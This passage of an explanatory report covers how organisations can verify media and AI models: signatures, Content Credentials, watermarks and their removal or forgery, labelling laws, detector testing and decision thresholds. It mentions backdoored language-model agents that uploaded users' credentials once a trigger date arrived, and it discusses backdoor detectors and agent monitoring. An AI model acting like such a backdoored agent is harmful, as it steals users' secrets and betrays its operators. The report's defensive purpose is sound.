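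Most models on Hugging Face have had no signature to check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million changes made to Hugging Face repositories in 2023 and found only about 1,240 with signatures, of which 296 were valid. On Maven Central, a repository of Java software that requires signatures, 97% of files were signed. The Hugging Face figures predate the OpenSSF standard and count an older type of signature, which the site still supports (*Signing commits with GPG*). NVIDIA now uses the OpenSSF standard to sign all the models it hosts in its own catalogue.

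### Signed records for media

Content Credentials apply the same method to images, video and sound. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, software companies and news organisations. A camera or program attaches a manifest that can list the device or AI tool used, the date and any edits. The manifest also contains a hash of the content, and the signature covers the whole manifest. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record.

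A validator checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, that the signature is valid and that the content matches the hash. Passing these checks shows that nobody has changed the file or its record since the signing, but not that the record is true. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a signer can include false information, for example when adding credentials to an old file.

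Content Credentials can help most with genuine recordings. A detector can at best find no signs of synthesis in a recording, which won't settle an argument with someone who calls it fake. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

Provenance records are easily lost because media rarely stays unchanged. A model file normally reaches the user exactly as the publisher released it, but platforms recompress images, and some delete the attached records. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can also remove them. Neither takes special skill, so ordinary users can lose a record by accident and forgers can easily remove one on purpose.

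### Watermarks that survive compression

An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when the attached provenance record is lost. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to make slight changes to a generated image and another to detect those changes later. The second network produces a score, so a watermark check has a threshold, misses and false alarms, like a deepfake detector. But detecting a watermark is much easier than detecting a deepfake, because developers designed the watermark to be found.

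In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Gowal, Bunel and colleagues tested a version of SynthID available to Google's partners on 10,000 images. They applied 30 common changes, such as compression and cropping, and set the detection threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Changes to the image | SynthID: watermarks found | WAM, an open alternative: watermarks found |
|---|---|---|
| Random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% |
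| Maximum strength | 99.72% | 83.4% |
| Several kinds combined, maximum strength | 98.1% | 56.0% |

These rates are far better than those of deepfake detectors on media in circulation. But the watermark test included only watermarked images, so its results don't apply to fakes from other generators. Google's researchers also chose the changes to the images, and none was a deliberate attack.

If 1% of the images an organisation checks have the watermark, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about 91% of positive results are correct. If only 0.1% of the images have it, that share falls to about half.

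### Removal and forgery

Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make attacks require substantial resources. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed nearly all watermarks from images with little loss of quality, and other work in which AI editing destroyed watermarks that had survived conventional changes. Text watermarks are weaker still, because paraphrasing can remove them and detection is unreliable on short passages.

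Attackers can also add a watermark to genuine media if they work out how the system produces it, which is easier when they can query a public checker. Gowal and colleagues suggest comparing the image with a database of the generator's output as well, so that a forged watermark alone isn't enough to pass an image off as generated. The company must then keep a compact description, or fingerprint, of every image it generates, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

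Young and colleagues describe an easier way to discredit a real photograph, which is to open it in an AI editing tool and erase a trivial detail. The tool adds an accurate watermark and an accurate signed record of the edit. A checker that reports only the watermark may then label the whole photograph as AI-generated. Showing the original and marking the edited area would let viewers see that the edit was trivial.

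The opposite attack makes a generated image look like a photograph. The attacker strips the image's provenance record and watermark, then signs it as a camera photo with a certificate stolen from a real device. Validators will accept the signature until someone reports the theft and the list of trusted signers changes.

To find out when a result is reliable, Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results from Content Credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and they came down to two situations:

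- The file has a valid signed manifest, and its content matches the hash.
- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the content matches the hash in that copy.

In both cases the file has to match a signed hash exactly, so a recompressed copy doesn't qualify even if its watermark is readable. The watermark may still lead an investigator to the original. The 20 combinations don't amount to a success rate of one third, because some are much more common than others. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until more companies adopt the standard.

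The analysis also assumes that signing takes place on a well-protected server. The owner of an ordinary computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, but phones are easier to secure. The latest version of the C2PA standard lets certificates show how secure the signing device was, but there is no agreed way yet to display this to users.

### Who adds marks, and what the law requires

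Recent Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone can add Content Credentials. Google had put SynthID watermarks on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to generated images since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and extended its marking to text in the EU in October. Uko (2026) reports in *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* that Anthropic is adding invisible watermarks and signed metadata to Claude's output worldwide.

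Checking these marks is still inconvenient. OpenAI's public checker recognises only content from OpenAI's own tools, so someone with a suspicious image may have to try several companies' checkers. Social media platforms also differ widely in whether they keep provenance information and how they display it.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the deadline for older systems was 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission's voluntary code, summarised by Addleshaw Goddard (2026), gives practical steps for compliance, and Anthropic has signed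 it. People and organisations that publish deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them, and Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that this duty had no grace period.

China and South Korea also have labelling rules in force. California's law goes further than the EU's in one respect. From January 2027 it will require large platforms to keep and display provenance data where feasible, and camera makers will have to offer it from 2028. The law also calls for marks that are extremely difficult to remove, which Young and colleagues say isn't technically achievable.

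### When there is no mark

These laws will increase the number of marked files, but a fraudster can use an open model that adds no mark or remove the mark from a commercial model's output. Suppose 10% of the videos an organisation checks are fake, and a fifth of the fakes still have a readable mark. A video without a mark then has about an 8% chance of being fake, only slightly less than the 10% before the check. If fewer fakes have a readable mark, the difference is even smaller.

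Finding no watermark in a text doesn't show that a person wrote it, as Southern (2026) explains in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion when it finds nothing. Missing Content Credentials are also weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because most genuine photographs don't have them.

A missing signature is much more informative when the supposed source signs everything and the file should have arrived unchanged. NVIDIA signs every model in its catalogue, so a user has good reason not to load a model that supposedly came from there but has no valid signature.

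## How should an organisation test a tool and act on its verdict?

Published error rates are measured on someone else's material, so an organisation should test a tool on its own material before paying for it. Even a small test can rule out an unsuitable tool. *Fusion Under Component Failure* reports that an ensemble of image detectors had an AUC of 99% on 2,000 portraits but 41% on 80 screenshots. With so few screenshots, the true figure could be from 27% to 55%. That range is too wide to rank detectors, but it shows that the ensemble performed much worse on screenshots than on portraits.

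### Testing on the organisation's own material

An organisation should take the clean items from the channels the tool will guard, such as recorded video calls, photographs attached to insurance claims, or models that engineers have downloaded. Confirmed fakes are usually rare in its own files, so the tester has to make some with recent generators. The fakes should go through the same calling software or upload form as the real items. Otherwise, a detector could tell them apart by their compression.

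A test of a code scanner needs malicious files from the past few months. A test of a backdoor scanner should include backdoors that work only some of the time. In one round of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that four teams' detectors had perfect AUCs on language models whose backdoors worked at least 95% of the time. On models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing, though there were only 12 such models.

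The vendor shouldn't see the test items in advance. In TrojAI, research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs to be tested on hidden models. The teams could still learn something about those models from their leaderboard scores, so the testers held back another set until the round ended. A cloud service receives every file a customer submits, so a buyer should use each test set for one decision and collect new items for the next.

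With the items ready, the test has four steps:

1. Decide what false positive rate is tolerable. A team that checks 1,000 items a day and can investigate ten false alarms can accept 1%.
2. Set the threshold on one group of clean items to meet that rate.
3. Check the rate on a second group of clean items.
4. Measure recall on the bad items at the same threshold, separately for each generator or type of attack.

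Fixing the false positive rate first matters because anyone can raise recall by lowering the threshold.

By the rule of three, about 300 clean items without a false alarm support a false positive rate below 1%. But that is a harsh test, since a tool with a true rate of 0.5% would raise at least one false alarm in 300 items 78% of the time. A larger test can allow a few:

| False alarms allowed | Clean items needed to support a rate below 1% |
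|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The tester should choose a row before starting, because adding items until the result looks good makes the tool seem better than it is.

The items should also be a random sample. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran one detector on 2,000 real photographs, and it flagged 5.5% of them. It flagged 11% of a subset of 200 that Ali used for other comparisons. A random subset would very rarely differ this much by chance, so this one was probably not typical of the whole.

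Measuring recall also requires a fair number of bad items. If a tool catches 80 of 100 fakes, its true recall could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. If it catches 320 of 400, the range narrows to 76–84%.

Finally, the tester should submit some files that the tool can't process properly, such as empty, damaged or tiny ones. The ensemble in *Fusion Under Component Failure* combined five scores. On a one-pixel image, four scores were missing and the fifth gave a 2% chance that the image was fake, but the ensemble reported 99.85%. One-pixel images are rare, but a software fault on Apple computers also removed three of the scores without warning. The same document then received a score of 100% on one run and 2% on another, so it's worth submitting some files twice.

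### What a vendor's accuracy figure should come with

A vendor's claim of "98% accuracy" is hard to interpret without these facts:

- the dataset, including which generators or attacks produced the bad items
- the date of the test and the version of the tool
- the threshold, and whether customers get the same one
- the share of items that were bad
- who ran the test and who paid for it

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against such a claim. Workado advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic text. The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to August 2025, settled the allegations. It forbids Workado from making claims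 about how well any AI content detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. A buyer of a deepfake detector can ask the vendor for the same kind of evidence.

Developers can also honestly report an accuracy figure that is too high. Ali notes that the developers of one open image detector reported 89.2% accuracy, while a later independent test found 75%.

Deshmukh and colleagues recommend that buyers look at AUC, the false positive rate and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) together. MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, such as those of a program that always answers "fake". TruthScan had an AUC of 92% but an MCC of only 0.32, because it missed most of the fakes at its default threshold. MCC still depends on the mix of real and fake items, so recall at a false positive rate the buyer can tolerate is more useful.

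A tool can also be too slow for its intended use. In the same study, Neural Defend took an average of 0.2 seconds per image and Reality Defender took 22 seconds. A 22-second wait may be acceptable for an insurance claim but not for a live call.

Buyers may eventually get better independent evidence. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026) describes a programme that tests detectors on problems such as fraud and impersonation. The results are meant to set standards for industry, but the programme was still unfinished in February 2026.

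### When to act on an alarm

Suppose that p is the chance that an alarm is right, M is the cost of ignoring a correct alarm, and F is the cost of acting on a false one. Ignoring the alarm costs p × M on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

When a false accusation and a miss are equally harmful, an alarm has to be more likely right than wrong before an organisation acts on it. It has to be almost certainly right when a false accusation is much worse.

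If a request is for $50,000 and calling the supposed sender on a known number costs $10 of staff time, the formula gives 10 / 50,010, so a call is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 0.02%. If 0.1% of such requests are fraudulent, an alarm from a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate raises that chance to about 2%, well above the threshold for calling.

But the original 0.1% chance of fraud already justifies a call, so the company should call back about every such request even if it has no detector. A clean result from the detector would lower the estimated chance to about 0.01%, but skipping the call to save $10 is justified only if recall is above about 81%. Recall is the least certain number in the calculation, and it can be far lower on a new generator.

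Dismissing an employee requires much stronger evidence. Suppose a detector flags a photographed receipt in an expense claim as AI-generated, and the company judges that dismissing an innocent person is 50 times as bad as keeping someone who forged a receipt. To justify dismissal, the alarm would need at least a 50/51 chance of being right, or about 98%. If 1% of receipts are fake, an alarm from the same detector is right only about 15% of the time.

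The alarm alone would justify dismissal only if the false positive rate were as low as about 0.018%. To support a rate that low, a tester would need to run about 16,500 genuine receipts through the tool without a false alarm. The alarm does justify asking the employee for the original photograph or asking the restaurant whether it issued the receipt, because a mistake at that stage does little harm.

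### Combining two tools

Ali compares the use of several detectors to a rule in Scottish criminal law, under which a crucial fact needs evidence from a second, independent source. An earlier example combined two independent detectors with 5% false positive rates. If each also has 90% recall, both miss a fake 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and the full comparison looks like this:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1% of items are bad |
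|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Either tool can raise the alarm | 99% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both tools must agree | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |

Accepting an alarm from either tool suits the payment request, where checking takes little effort. Requiring both tools to agree suits cases where a false accusation would do serious harm, although even 77% is well below the 98% in the dismissal example.

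Ali tested three open detectors on 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 real photographs. When a flag from any one detector was enough, they caught 95.7% of the fakes but also flagged 20.7% of the photographs. Requiring at least two to agree lowered those figures to 69.5% and 1.7%. Requiring all three to agree produced no false alarms but caught only 6.5% of the fakes, because one of the detectors caught very few by itself.

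The detectors tended to raise false alarms on the same photographs. Thirty-three photographs drew false alarms from at least two detectors, whereas independent errors would have produced about 19 such cases. The photographs were at least 12 years old, so the rates may differ for pictures from current phones. Ali also did not test whether a stricter threshold on a single detector would have worked as well as requiring agreement.

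Similar tools tend to make the same errors. Two code scanners with similar denylists can miss the same attack, as PickleScan and ModelScan did with all 3,000 new malicious files in the test described earlier. Deepfake detectors trained on the same fakes can fail on the same new generator. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, two versions of one detector with the same design but different training disagreed on 14% of images, compared with 34% for the average pair of detectors in the ensemble.

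Backdoor detectors also tend to make the same mistakes. In nine of 12 TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. Reese and colleagues tried two ways of combining detectors in nine rounds. At least one combination beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the models used to fit the combinations, but in only five rounds on new models. A combination therefore needs its own test on new items. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from a single team in both rounds where the researchers compared the two.

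Tools can also complement each other better when they are trained on different data. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), a face detector trained on conventional deepfakes had an AUC of 90%, and one trained only on real videos had 91.3%. Averaging their scores gave an AUC of 94%.

For organisations that use several tools, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, found that it's better to have people review the items whose average score is closest to 50% than the items on which the tools disagree most. If all the tools score an item 50%, they agree perfectly, but the verdict is as likely to be wrong as right. When reviewers could check 10% of items, the share of errors they found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower if the items were chosen by disagreement. The scores were simulated, so real detectors may behave differently.

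### Precautions that don't depend on detection

A call-back works only if the employee takes the number from the company's own records, not from the message or the meeting invitation. The rule should cover changes of bank details as well as payments, with no exceptions for urgent requests or requests from senior managers, because fraudsters often imitate both. A call-back also catches impostors who use a hacked email account instead of a deepfake. It fails if the fraudster controls the real person's phone or that person is involved in the fraud, so large payments should also need a second approver.

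For downloaded models, the most detailed official advice is NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which security agencies from eight countries issued jointly in March 2026. It recommends checking models on retrieval and monitoring them continuously afterwards. It also recommends weight-only formats and weights-only loading wherever possible, which it says rarely have significant disadvantages. Organisations should quarantine outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it.

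The same quarantine makes sense for models. An engineer can first load a new model on a disposable machine with no internet access, passwords or company files. If the scanner missed malicious code in the model file, that code will have little to steal and no way to send it out.

Isolation during loading doesn't stop a backdoor that activates months later, so a deployed model also needs restricted permissions. The backdoored agents described earlier uploaded users' credentials once the date reached 2026. Even if nobody had known about the backdoor, that attack would have failed had the agents had no access to the credentials, or had the network allowed connections only to approved addresses.

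Monitoring can catch some of what gets past these restrictions. The organisation can record an agent's tool calls and hold unusual ones for approval. Microsoft recommends using its backdoor scanner as part of a broader defence that includes monitoring in production. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's origin with runtime filtering and monitoring. They also recommend having a dedicated "red team" attack models before they go into critical systems.

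The joint guidance also advises keeping a list of all AI components and a plan for responding to incidents. With such a list, an organisation that learns of a malicious model can quickly find every system that uses it.

### When to test again

Retesting deepfake detectors at least every three months seems sensible, although none of these sources gives a fixed interval. The Alan Turing Institute's detector had only 64% recall on data about six months newer than its training data, and BitMind released new versions every two or three months. An organisation should also retest after a vendor changes the model or threshold, after its own calling software changes, and when a major new generator appears.

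A small monthly check can reveal a large drop in recall between full tests. Suppose a detector's recall was 90% at the last full test, and each month someone submits 30 fakes from current generators. If recall is still 90%, the chance of eight or more misses is less than 1%. If recall has fallen to 64%, the chance is about 90%. The organisation can treat eight or more misses in a month as a reason to run a full test.

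It makes sense to rescan every model still in use after each scanner update, because a file that passed in January may contain a function that the scanner's developers added to the denylist in March.
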